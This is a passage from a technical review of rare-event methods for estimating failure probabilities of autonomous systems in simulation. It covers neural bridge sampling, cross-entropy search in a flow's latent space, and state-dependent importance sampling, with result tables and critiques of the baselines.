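The program sets β_(k+1) to the largest β for which the average of exp((β − β_k)[γ − f(x)]_-) over the current samples is at least α, which Sinha and colleagues set to 0.3. Each full step therefore makes failures about 3.3 times as common. A second condition shortens the last step so that the share of failures does not exceed a chosen level s. Unlike NOFIS, this method does not require the user to set a schedule of levels.

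For the drone that crashes in gusts of 4.75 or more, let the safety score be minus the gust strength. Multiplying the standard bell curve by the penalty moves the curve's centre to about β, as long as β is well below 4.75. The first two values of β are 0.26 and 0.54, and the ninth is about 3.7. After eleven steps, 57.4% of the samples are crashes, so the failure probability is 0.3¹¹ × 0.574 ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁶.

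### Moving the samples with gradients

At each new level, the program first resamples, copying each sample in proportion to ρ_(k+1)/ρ_k, so conditions closer to failure get more copies. It then spreads the copies out with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that treats each sample as a ball with a position and a momentum.

1. Map the condition x to a point y in the flow's latent space and draw a random momentum.
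2. If the run at x was safe, push the momentum in the direction that lowers the safety score, with a strength proportional to β.
3. Rotate position and momentum together by a small angle. This is the exact motion of a ball on a spring, and it suits a target that the flow has turned into a standard Gaussian.
4. Map the new point back to a condition, simulate it and apply a second push with the slope found there.
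5. Accept or reject the new condition with a probability that corrects for errors along the path.

The rotation explores likely conditions, and the pushes move the sample towards failure. The last step accepts or rejects the sample using the true target density, so a badly trained flow causes more rejections but does not change the distribution that the chain converges to.

Hamiltonian moves preserve volume, so they need only first derivatives of the simulator. Plain gradient descent would be simpler, but it squeezes samples together, and correcting for this requires second derivatives. Sinha and colleagues note that in a two-input test problem, gradient descent collapses all the samples onto two lines.

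### Bridge estimates and the role of the flow

The program now has N samples from each of two neighbouring targets and needs the ratio of their integrals. Bridge sampling uses both sets:

Z_k/Z_(k−1) ≈ [average of √(ρ_k/ρ_(k−1)) over samples from target k−1] / [average of √(ρ_(k−1)/ρ_k) over samples from target k].

The precision of an estimated ratio depends on how much its two targets overlap. Sinha and colleagues measure this overlap by G, the integral of the square root of the product of the two normalised densities, which is 1 for identical targets and 0 for targets that do not overlap. With N independent samples from each target, the relative squared error of one ratio is (2/N)(1/G² − 1). For two normal densities with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, 1/G² is 2.72, so 1,000 samples from each give a relative error of about 6%.

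Shifting each set of samples back to zero would make the two curves identical. The shift changes neither integral, so their ratio stays the same, but the error in estimating it disappears. Sinha and colleagues do this, which is called warping, with a masked autoregressive flow, which scales and shifts each coordinate by amounts that depend on the coordinates before it. At each level, the program fits a flow that maps the current samples to a standard Gaussian. If two neighbouring flows were perfect, both warped densities would be multiples of the same Gaussian, and every sample would give the exact ratio.

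The flow therefore helps with the estimate but is not the proposal, because no step draws conditions from it and weights them by p(x)/q(x). Sinha and colleagues mention that the trained flows can be reused as importance samplers for anything between nominal behaviour and failure, but they report no test of this. Importance sampling from a flow that covers all the failures would have the advantage of being unbiased for any number of samples, whereas the guarantees for the bridge estimate hold only in the limit of many samples and long chains.

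Jia and Seljak (2019) had already combined normalizing flows with bridge sampling in *Normalizing Constant Estimation with Gaussianized Bridge Sampling*. They fitted a flow to samples from a Bayesian posterior and used bridge sampling to compute the posterior's normalizing constant. Sinha and colleagues added the path from nominal conditions to failures and the use of simulator gradients to follow it.

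### Cost and error bound

With N samples, K levels and T moves per sample at each level, the total number of simulations is

N(1 + KT) + 2KN.

The first term covers simulator runs for the initial samples and the chain moves, and the second covers runs for the warped bridge estimate. To compare two warped targets, the program maps each sample's latent point back through the neighbouring level's flow, which produces one new condition to simulate per sample in each direction. With N = 1,000, T = 8 and K = 9, the initial samples and chain moves take 73,000 runs and the warping takes 18,000, or 91,000 in total. Training the flows takes no simulator runs.

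Sinha and colleagues prove that, if 1/G² is at most D for every pair of neighbours, the relative squared error is at most

2KD/N.

For K = 9, N = 1,000 and D = 2, the bound is 0.036, which means an error of at most 19%. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of 1/P_F, so at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ the method would need about 18 levels and 181,000 runs, with an error of at most 27% if D is still 2. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 14 billion runs to get a 27% error.

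The bound assumes that N is large and that the chains are well mixed, meaning that they have run long enough for their starting points not to matter. It also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues concede is difficult to guarantee for a deep network. Mixing is the more serious assumption, because the estimate omits any failure region that the chains never reach. Suppose that only one of 1,000 samples is on the way to a second region, and that its weight is average. Resampling then drops it with a probability of 37%, and later moves may never reach that region. The estimate would then converge on the probability of the first region alone.

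Sinha and colleagues point out that every quantity in their error formula can be estimated from a single run of the method. However, the estimated error would be just as small if the chains had missed a region.

Without a flow, the theory implies a tighter limit on the error than the bound suggests. Each ratio ρ_k/ρ_(k−1) is at most 1 and averages at least 0.3, so 1/G² is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The relative squared error should then be at most 0.06 for K = 9 and N = 1,000. A much larger measured error means that the chains did not mix.

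### The simulators

Sinha and colleagues used six test cases. The first is an artificial problem with two normally distributed inputs, where a run fails if the second input is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. This gives two separate failure regions and an exact failure probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

In the second experiment, MountainCar, a small neural network drives a weak car out of a valley. Other researchers had formally verified this controller, proving that it scores above 90 from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues tested it outside the proof's conditions by adding a tiny random starting velocity with a standard deviation of 0.01. The controller then failed to exceed 90 about 16 times in a million.

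Two more cases simulate a rocket landing in gusty wind. Each flight lasts 20 seconds and uses five random numbers for the wind in each second, for a total of 100 inputs. A landing fails if it is 15 metres or more from the centre of the pad. The thrusters that correct the flight path have 15% of the main engine's thrust on Rocket1 and 10% on Rocket2.

The last two cases are agents for CarRacing, a video game in which the controller sees only images of the track. Twelve checkpoints, each with a random angle and radius, define the track and give 24 inputs. One agent, AttentionAgentRacer, selects the most relevant patches of each image, and the other, WorldModelRacer, uses a learned model of how the images change. Their average scores over two million runs were almost equal, at 903 and 899. A run fails if the score is 150 or less.

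Gradients are hard to obtain from the game, which includes a rendering engine, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process (a smooth statistical interpolation) to the latest 1,000 simulations and used its gradients instead. A single run could take a minute, so 91,000 runs would take up to 16 hours on one of their 96-core machines.

### Results with and without the flow

The experiments compared plain Monte Carlo, neural bridge sampling with and without the flow, and adaptive multilevel splitting. The last is closely related to subset simulation and uses hard thresholds and no gradients. The version without the flow used ten moves per level instead of eight, so it had exactly as many runs as the version with the flow. The main text gives budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 runs, but the appendix lists 71,000 to 111,000.

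The table shows relative squared errors over 10 trials, so 0.01 corresponds to an error of 10%. The expected error for plain Monte Carlo is 1/(N P_F), calculated from the listed number of runs.

| System | Failure probability | Runs | Plain, expected | Plain, measured | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 | 2.50 | 1.1821 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
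| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 | 0.62 | 0.2410 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 |
| Rocket1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 0.48 | 1.1039 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
| Rocket2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 | 0.059 | 0.0865 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 0.44 | 1.0866 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 | 1.04 | 0.9508 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 |

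The version with the flow had the smallest error in all six cases. The flow reduced the squared error by a factor of 10 on the artificial problem and 6.4 on WorldModelRacer, but only from 0.0129 to 0.0102 on Rocket1. With ten trials per method, a ratio of up to about four could arise by chance. The reductions for MountainCar, Rocket2 and AttentionAgentRacer are therefore each borderline, but chance is unlikely to explain a smaller error in all six cases.

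The small number of trials also affects the comparison with plain Monte Carlo. On MountainCar, plain Monte Carlo happened to have an error of 0.24, well below the expected 0.62. Sinha and colleagues report that splitting and the version without a flow did worse than plain Monte Carlo there, but neither method's error was above the expected figure. On AttentionAgentRacer, plain Monte Carlo's error was by chance higher than expected. The flow version is nearly five times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo when compared with the measured error, but only about twice as efficient when compared with the expected error.

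On the artificial problem and both rockets, the error of the version without a flow stayed within the theoretical limit. For MountainCar and the two racers, its error was 6 to 15 times the limit, so the chains had not mixed. Sinha and colleagues attribute the MountainCar result to the shape of the failure region, which is thin and sharply curved. The inexact gradients may have added to the problem for the racers.

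Poor overlap could account for at most 0.06 of AttentionAgentRacer's error of 0.90, but the flow reduced that error to 0.23. This suggests that most of the improvement came from easier moves in the latent space, though Sinha and colleagues did not test the two uses of the flow separately.

The low error on the artificial problem is good evidence that the method found both failure regions. A trial that missed one region would estimate half the true probability, giving a squared error of 0.25 and raising the ten-trial average to at least 0.025, but the measured average was 0.0051. However, the two regions are mirror images with equal probability, so neither was especially hard to find.

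The racers' results are less conclusive because their reference probabilities came from only two million plain runs, which contained about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other. Sinha and colleagues therefore reported only the variance of the estimates, which would not reveal a failure region that every trial missed. A two-dimensional projection of the failed runs showed two distinct kinds of failure for AttentionAgentRacer and one for WorldModelRacer. A flow has difficulty mapping two separate groups onto one Gaussian, which may help explain the larger error for AttentionAgentRacer, though the agents differ in other ways too.

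Neural bridge sampling would have helped an engineer evaluate the rocket designs. Sinha and colleagues asked whether each design failed less than once in 100,000 landings. Both plain simulation and neural bridge sampling could show that Rocket2 did not meet this standard, but only neural bridge sampling could show confidently that Rocket1 also missed it. The failures came mainly from gusts at high and medium altitude.

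### Baselines, gradients and the nominal distribution

Sinha and colleagues did not run the cross-entropy method, although Sinha and O'Kelly had used it for the highway study two years earlier. The experiments therefore do not show whether neural bridge sampling improves on a fitted Gaussian or Gaussian mixture. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which supplied the settings for the splitting baseline, rejects the cross-entropy method because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of inputs. This argument is reasonable for the rocket, which has 100 inputs, but not for MountainCar, which has two.

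The way runs are counted also favours neural bridge sampling, which uses gradients. Sinha and colleagues count one simulator call as returning both the score and its gradient, while splitting needs only the score. If the rocket simulator did not supply gradients, an engineer could estimate them by changing each of the 100 inputs in turn. The 72,000 moves for Rocket1 would then take up to 7.2 million extra runs. Plain Monte Carlo with that many runs would have a squared error of about 0.006, lower than the 0.0102 of neural bridge sampling.

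In an interview for VentureBeat's *AI researchers devise failure detection method for safety critical machine learning*, O'Kelly presented the method as a way to test systems whose makers "don't want to tell you what's inside the black box". Such a system would not usually supply gradients, so the tester would need to fit a surrogate. The two cases that used one had the largest errors, typically 48% and 35% for a single run of the method.

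The method also assumes that the nominal distribution is known. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence in the system. In MountainCar, for example, a small change in the assumed starting velocity raised the failure rate from provably zero to a measurable level.

### Objections from reviewers

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews (NeurIPS, 2020). One reviewer objected that the penalty has a kink at the failure threshold, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes a smooth target and reversible moves. The reviewer raised the paper's score but wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." The meta-review praised the method and asked for evidence that the combined algorithm was valid.

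According to the final paper, the accept-or-reject step gives the right distribution in the long run even when the target has kinks. This seems correct. Each push changes only the momentum, by an amount that depends only on the position, so it preserves volume and can be reversed whether or not the slope is smooth. A kink can cause more rejections, and a sudden jump in the score can cause many more. The chains would then mix slowly, which is a practical problem but not an error in the algorithm.

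The same reviewer doubted that 50 million plain runs were enough for a reference probability. For Rocket1, they would contain about 1,150 failures and give a relative standard error of about 3%, which is small enough to judge errors of 10%. Another reviewer asked for more comparisons with other sampling methods.

### Later methods

Several researchers have since combined flows with gradually changing targets for general statistical problems. Arbel, Matthews and Doucet (2021), in *Annealed Flow Transport Monte Carlo*, train a flow at each step to carry the samples to the next target, then correct them by reweighting and Markov chain moves. *Continual Repeated Annealed Flow Transport Monte Carlo* (2022) extends this approach and notes that the chain moves can handle some of what a flow does badly, such as separating one group of samples into two. For bridge sampling, *Improving Bridge estimators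 via f-GAN* (2021) trains a flow to increase the overlap between two distributions directly. Sinha and colleagues had avoided this because each training step would require new simulations.

A flow can also make it easier to lose a region. *Adaptive Monte Carlo augmented with normalizing flows* (2021) explains that when the flow itself proposes moves and learns the more likely region first, it can move all the samples there, leaving no data for the less likely one. The paper suggests using a separate flow for each region. *Channelling Multimodality Through a Unimodalizing Transport* (2024) instead chooses at random among several invertible maps that bring separate peaks together before the bridge estimate, and includes a version with neural networks. In their refinement step, Lorek and colleagues start the flow from the Gaussian mixture they have already fitted, so it does not have to split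 a single Gaussian.

Other work keeps the softened failure boundary but replaces the flow or the gradients. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) moves a group of samples with random steps that adapt to the group's shape. Linear stretching of the inputs does not affect the method, so it handles a simple form of the distortion that Sinha and colleagues remove with a flow. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) uses chains designed for black-box models and starts them from failures found in a separate search, which can cover several regions.

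In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center use almost the same penalty as neural bridge sampling but replace its separate levels with a continuous range. Their method needs only a rough distance to failure, not its gradient. Because Markov chains are very sensitive to their starting point, the method first trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find a likely failure and starts the chains there. This avoids a long search, but chains that all start from one failure may not reach other kinds. Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on two simple examples.

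Neural bridge sampling adapts whole trajectories directly. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, argue that trajectories with many time steps are too complex for this. They instead train a proposal that chooses each disturbance according to the simulation's current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use a proposal of this kind and report more accurate estimates on four systems than plain Monte Carlo, the cross-entropy method and a reinforcement-learning sampler. They did not compare it with neural bridge sampling.

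Sinha later worked on a different approach with Nikdel and other colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), they estimated how often near-accidents occur in 44,911 recorded stretches of driving when each is simulated again with a driving planner. They fitted a Gaussian process to a few dozen simulated results and used it to choose which recordings to simulate next. The search therefore doesn't need a simulation for each chain move, which they describe as a main advantage over the 2020 method. Hamiltonian moves also don't suit a fixed set of recordings, because there is nothing to simulate between recordings.

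They did not run neural bridge sampling for comparison. Instead, they calculated that basic multilevel splitting would need at least 2,973 simulations to match the precision they reached with 2,296. The event they estimated had a probability of 1%, far higher than that of the failures in the 2020 experiments, so the calculation does not show which method would be better for very rare failures.

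## Simulator experiments with cross-entropy search inside a trained flow

Kruse and colleagues tested their method against the cross-entropy method, which the developers of neural bridge sampling did not do. Their method trains one flow before the search for failures begins. They ran the same searches on three simulated vehicles, once in the flow's latent space and once in ordinary space.

### Searching in latent space

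In this method, x is the outcome of a run, such as a vehicle's position and heading, not the random conditions that led to it.

1. Run the simulator many times under nominal conditions and record the outcomes.
2. Train a flow T on the outcomes by maximum likelihood.
3. Collect example failures, either from the training runs or by marking the corners of an unsafe region by hand, and map them into latent space with T⁻¹.
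4. Enclose each group of failures in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.
5. Search the latent space with the cross-entropy method or with sequential importance sampling, which resamples and uses Markov chain moves between intermediate targets. The safety score is the distance to the nearest ellipsoid.
6. Compute the estimate from the weighted latent samples, and map them back through T to see what the failures look like.

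An ellipsoid is the set of points u with |Au + b| ≤ 1, so the program finds the matrix A and vector b that give the smallest-volume ellipsoid containing every example. This problem is convex, and standard software solves it quickly.

The weights are also easy to compute. Mapping a latent sample to an outcome divides both the nominal density and the proposal density by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels in the ratio. The weight is therefore p(u)/q(u), where p(u) is a standard normal density and q(u) is the fitted proposal.

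The latent space suits Gaussian proposals because training gives the outcomes roughly the same spread in every direction there. In the crescent example from the first section, the coupling layer maps the latent point (2, 0) to the outcome (2, 4). Moving one unit to the right in ordinary space gives the outcome (3, 4), which corresponds to the latent point (3, −5) and is about three million times less likely than (2, 4). Moving one unit to the right in latent space gives (3, 0), which is only 12 times less likely than (2, 0). A round Gaussian of unit width therefore wastes far fewer samples on near-impossible outcomes in latent space than in ordinary space.

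### Three simulated vehicles

The first system is a ground robot that drives at constant speed for 40 seconds and may reverse its turning direction after 15. Its outcome has three variables, and failure means the outcome falls in either of two cubes. The second is a racecar drifting around a corner. It has eight outcome variables, and failure means an extreme yaw angle or yaw rate. The third is an F-16 fighter whose ground-collision avoidance system has to pull it out of a dive. It has 12 outcome variables, and failure means extreme pitch or low altitude.

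The failure probabilities are 0.72%, 0.62% and 0.43%, far higher than in most of the earlier benchmarks. The table gives the results published in the AAAI proceedings, as means and standard deviations over 100 trials for the robot and racecar and 20 for the F-16. Coverage is the share of real failures with at least one generated sample nearby.

| System and search | Error, latent | Error, ordinary | Coverage, latent | Coverage, ordinary | Samples, latent | Samples, ordinary |
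|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cross-entropy | +46.2 ± 5.6% | −92.4 ± 0.7% | 0.787 | 0.486 | 6,600 | 9,000 |
| Robot, sequential | +49.6 ± 21.0% | −91.3 ± 1.8% | 0.704 | 0.512 | 8,520 | 10,540 |
| Racecar, cross-entropy | −4.0 ± 1.2% | −95.7 ± 0.3% | 0.813 | 0.579 | 39,900 | 49,900 |
| Racecar, sequential | −5.4 ± 8.2% | −95.2 ± 0.8% | 0.789 | 0.614 | 51,000 | 62,900 |
| F-16, cross-entropy | −61.1 ± 0.1% | −100.0 ± 0.0% | 0.584 | 0.042 | 400,000 | 900,000 |
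| F-16, sequential | −66.4 ± 0.4% | −100.0 ± 0.0% | 0.571 | 0.051 | 505,000 | 1,205,000 |

Latent search had better coverage than ordinary search in every case and converged with 19 to 58% fewer samples. On the F-16, ordinary search found almost no failures.

### Doubts about the ordinary-space baseline

The ordinary-space errors for the robot and racecar are suspiciously consistent. The estimates were all more than 90% too low, with spreads of less than two percentage points, whereas a search that sometimes misses failures should give widely varying estimates.

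The ordinary-space search for the robot probably worked well but estimated the failure probability under the wrong nominal distribution. This is an inference, since the paper does not specify the nominal density used in ordinary space. The smallest ellipsoid around a unit cube is a sphere with a radius of 0.87. Kruse and colleagues had scaled the three outcome variables to zero mean and unit variance. If the search assumed that these variables followed a standard normal distribution, the two spheres would have a total probability of 5.65 × 10⁻⁴. That is 92.2% below the reference probability of 0.0072, close to the published errors of −92.4% and −91.3%.

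If so, the errors from the ordinary-space search on the robot do not measure how well that search found failures, and the racecar errors may have the same cause. Comparing the errors would then overstate the advantage of searching in latent space.

Coverage is better evidence. A wrong nominal distribution could lower it too, though, because the weights shape the fitted proposal. On the racecar, cross-entropy search reached a coverage of 0.813 in latent space and 0.579 in ordinary space. The latent-space estimates were only about 4% too low.

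### Repeatable errors on the F-16 and the robot

The latent F-16 estimates were 61% too low but varied by only 0.1 percentage points between trials. An engineer who repeated the search 20 times would get almost identical estimates and could easily conclude that they were accurate.

The search never runs the simulator, so its estimate converges on the probability that the flow assigns to the ellipsoids. Writing F for the true failure set and E for the ellipsoids, the ratio of the estimate to the true value is

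[P_flow(F) / P(F)] × [P_flow(E) / P_flow(F)].

The first factor measures the error from using the flow as the nominal distribution p, and the second measures the error from using the ellipsoids as the failure set. Drawing more samples changes neither factor. For the F-16, their product is 0.39 if the search covered both ellipsoids. Kruse and colleagues do not report the factors separately, so their sizes are inferred in what follows.

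A flow can easily give failures too little probability because they have little influence on its training. Only 0.43% of F-16 runs failed. If the flow underestimated the probability of failure by 61% and matched everything else, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0014, which an engineer watching the training curve would be unlikely to notice.

The ellipsoids could also leave out many failures, even if they contain every example used to build them, because Kruse and colleagues used a small subset of the training data. An ellipsoid in 12 dimensions has 90 adjustable numbers. A standard result on convex problems then implies that if m random failures determine the ellipsoid, the average share of new failures outside it is at most 90/(m + 1). This bound is 4.5% with 2,000 examples and 60% with 150.

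The estimates could also be consistently too low because the search settled on the same ellipsoid in every trial and missed the other. The cross-entropy and sequential searches gave similar answers, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The robot's overestimate probably comes from the ellipsoids. A sphere around a cube has 2.7 times the cube's volume, so it includes many safe outcomes, and an ellipsoid drawn around the cube's image in latent space can include many too. Kruse and colleagues chose enclosing ellipsoids partly because this choice is conservative, and they suggest that ellipsoids fitted inside the failure region could reduce the overestimate.

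Two counts would separate these causes without new simulations. Drawing a million samples from the flow and counting how many meet the original failure criterion would test the flow. Mapping the ten million reference runs into latent space and counting how many land in the ellipsoids would show how well the ellipsoids match the real failures.

### The simulations used to train the flow

The sample counts in the table cover only evaluations of the ellipsoid distance, which take very little time. They leave out the simulator runs, which took most of the computation and were all used to train the flow. The next table shows how accurate an estimate would be if it came from counting the failures among those training runs. The last column gives the number of plain runs needed to match the accuracy of the latent cross-entropy search.

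| System | Training runs | Expected error from counting failures | Typical error of latent search | Plain runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100,000 | 3.7% | 47% | 640 |
| Racecar | 500,000 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 92,000 |
| F-16 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 61% | 620 |

The F-16 training set should contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would estimate the failure probability to within about 1.5%. The flow's estimate from the same data was 61% too low. Counting would also have been more accurate on the other two systems.

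Kruse and colleagues argue that a trained flow is useful when the definition of failure changes but the distribution of outcomes does not. Stored simulation results are also useful in this case. If engineers tighten a safety limit, they can recount the failures in the old runs. A million runs give an error of 10% or less for any event with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴.

Reusing the flow could be worthwhile for rarer events. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the stored runs would contain about one example, while the flow can generate thousands. But the flow's estimate would then depend on a tail where it had almost no training data, so engineers would need other evidence that the tail was right. The flow could also quickly generate extra failure examples for uses where their exact frequency matters less. Even then, the samples are outcomes and do not show which gusts or sensor errors would produce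 them.

### Proposals that respond to the simulation's state

The state-dependent proposals mentioned in the previous section keep the known nominal distribution and learn from simulator runs. In the version by Delecki and colleagues, who include two members of the same Stanford group, small neural networks read the simulation's current state s and set the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for the next disturbance. If d(x|s) is the nominal distribution of a disturbance and q(x|s) the proposal, a run of T steps has the weight

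w = [d(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)].

The vehicle's own actions and movements have the same probabilities under both distributions, so those probabilities cancel. The method therefore needs no internal model of the vehicle, but the proposal must read the simulator's state.

A simple Gaussian proposal is much more flexible when it depends on the state. In one test, random torques disturb an inverted pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. The trained proposal pushes left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. The early random torques determine which way it falls, so a single Gaussian per state covers both failure regions. The cross-entropy baseline, whose proposal does not depend on the state, pushes in only one direction.

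State dependence also helps control the weights in long runs. Delecki and colleagues' F-16 test has 200 steps with six disturbances each, or 1,200 random inputs. Shifting every input by a tenth of its standard deviation would make the average squared weight about 160,000. A state-dependent proposal can leave most steps almost unchanged and concentrate its changes on the few that matter. In the F-16 test, the proposal learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

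Training starts with a proposal that matches the nominal distribution. The program keeps a set of runs and, in each round, simulates a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. It replaces the old run with the new one with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old), where w̃ is the importance weight multiplied by a smooth factor close to 1 for failures and close to 0 for clearly safe runs. It then adjusts the networks to make the resulting set of runs more likely, which approximately minimises the forward KL divergence. The final estimate uses every simulated run, so none are used only for training.

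Delecki and colleagues tested each of four systems in ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table shows the average relative error and its standard deviation. The figures for plain Monte Carlo are the theoretical standard deviations.

| System | Failure probability | Random inputs | Plain, expected | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement-learning sampler | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | ± 101% | −54 ± 5% | −41 ± 28% | −4 ± 6% |
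| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | ± 58% | −22 ± 11% | −26 ± 55% | −2 ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | ± 95% | −18 ± 50% | −91 ± 10% | −5 ± 27% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | ± 55% | +63 ± 175% | −91 ± 45% | +6 ± 10% |

The state-dependent proposal was the most accurate in all four cases and roughly 12 to 200 times as efficient as plain simulation. Its small average errors are hard to interpret because the reference probabilities, each estimated from ten million plain simulation runs, are uncertain by 4 to 7%.

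On the pendulum, the cross-entropy estimate was close to half the true value, as expected for a proposal that missed one of two equally likely failure regions. This baseline is fairly weak because it can neither respond to the state nor use several components, so it has little chance of covering both regions. Delecki and colleagues tested neither a flow nor a Gaussian mixture over whole runs, so their results show the value of responding to the state more clearly than the value of neural networks in general.

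### Simpler Gaussians and the F-16

Another paper from the Stanford group improves the Gaussian mixture without using a neural network. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, restrict each component's covariance to

C = σ²I + WWᵀ,

where W has only eight columns. Each component can stretch in eight directions of its own choosing and has the same width σ in all the others. With 202 inputs, a full covariance matrix has 20,503 free entries, whereas this version has about 1,600. The cross-entropy method kept 2,000 elite samples per round for eight components, or about 250 each, which is far too few to fit the full matrix reliably.

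On four test problems with 40 to 200 inputs and failure probabilities near 10⁻³, the low-rank mixture's average error was at most 2.4%. Estimates from an ordinary mixture fitted by the cross-entropy method were more than 99% too low on all four. The low-rank mixture used 30,000 runs, and plain Monte Carlo would have an error of about 19% with the same number.

It did much worse on an F-16 test with drifting roll and pitch sensors. Three papers from this group therefore tested a different learned proposal on a version of the F-16 system. Their disturbances and failure probabilities differ, so the tests are not directly comparable, but each can be compared with plain simulation using the same number of simulator runs.

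| Method | Failure probability | Simulator runs | Relative error | Plain Monte Carlo, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy in a flow's latent space | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | −61.1 ± 0.1% | ± 1.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a low-rank mixture | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69,000 | −49 ± 62% | ± 15% |
| State-dependent neural Gaussian | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 | +6 ± 10% | ± 55% |

Only the state-dependent proposal did better than plain simulation, and it did so on the rarest failures.

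The low-rank tests also show that coverage scores can be misleading. On the F-16, the ordinary mixtures had higher coverage than the low-rank ones (0.654 compared with 0.517 for the cross-entropy versions), but they produced only aerodynamic stalls, while the low-rank mixtures produced both stalls and ground collisions. The score measures closeness between sequences of 202 disturbances, and distance between such sequences apparently does not separate the two kinds of failure well. The coverage gains of latent search are more meaningful because they are measured on 3 to 12 outcome variables, but they do not show whether the weights are right either.

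### Learned disturbances on robots and a commercial truck

By 2026, researchers were using learned disturbance policies on more realistic systems, mostly to find failures rather than to estimate their probability. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2026) trains a network to score how likely a robot is to fail under each candidate disturbance. The method uses these scores to choose training scenarios, and mixes in a fixed share ε of uniform sampling so that no candidate has zero probability.

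This share works like a defensive mixture, but because it is applied at every step, it only weakly limits the weight of a whole run. If the nominal distribution is uniform, each step's weight is at most 1/ε, so the limit over T steps is (1/ε)^T, or 10²⁰ for ε = 0.1 and 20 steps. The limit would stay at 10 if the sampler instead decided once per run, with probability ε, to draw all disturbances from the nominal distribution. He and colleagues recognise that products of weights can become large, and they describe their risk score as a ranking, not a calibrated probability.

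*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford group tested a commercial self-driving truck with the company Torc Robotics. They added noise to the truck's estimate of the position of a car cutting in front of it. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs. A reinforcement-learning policy that chose the noise step by step caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, after 1,000 training runs and a search over 15 settings with 300 runs each.

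The policy's failures tended to follow a single pattern, and they were much less likely under the noise model than those from a diffusion model tested alongside it. A weighted estimate from the policy could therefore miss the failures that matter most. Warner and colleagues did not compute such an estimate or run the cross-entropy method, so their experiment does not show how either learned method would compare with that method as an estimator. The 2,000 collision-free runs support a rough upper bound of 0.15%, at 95% confidence, on the collision probability under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues set that noise as an upper limit for acceptable sensors and did not measure it on a real truck.

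## Flows fitted to recorded traffic or to very few failures

In the tests of the commercial truck, the engineers chose the noise level themselves. Engineers who model other drivers can use data, because drones and cameras have recorded many thousands of vehicles in ordinary traffic. They can fit the nominal distribution to these recordings, and they can also train a proposal on them without running the simulator. The recordings contain almost no crashes, which limits both uses.

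### Splitting a scenario over time

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Rare Events*, trained a proposal this way for a car that follows another on a highway. Their method, TrimFlow, describes a scenario by its starting state s₁ and the manoeuvres m₁, …, m_T of the surrounding traffic. In their test, the state is the speeds of both cars and the gap between them, and the manoeuvre is the leading car's acceleration. They assume that each manoeuvre depends only on the current state, so the density of a whole scenario is

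p(x) = p(s₁) · p(m₁|s₁) · … · p(m_T|s_T), where p(m|s) = p(m, s)/p(s).

Two densities are therefore enough for a scenario of any length, one over states and one over states and manoeuvres jointly. Ye and colleagues modelled both as Gaussian mixtures, fitted to highD, a dataset of vehicle trajectories recorded on German highways.

The recordings contain too few collisions to train a flow on, so the team replaced the pass-or-fail indicator with a smooth risk factor, D(s) = exp(−TTC), where TTC is the time-to-collision in seconds. A state one second from impact gets about 55 times the weight of a state five seconds from impact. They then trained two Real NVP flows by weighted maximum likelihood, one to approximate p(s)D(s) and the other p(m, s)D(s), each up to a constant. The weights depend only on the states, so training requires no simulator runs.

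1. Draw a starting state from the first flow.
2. Draw the leading car's acceleration from the ratio of the two flows. The program proposes accelerations at random and accepts each with a probability proportional to that ratio.
3. Simulate one time step, then return to step 2 until the cars collide or ten steps have passed.
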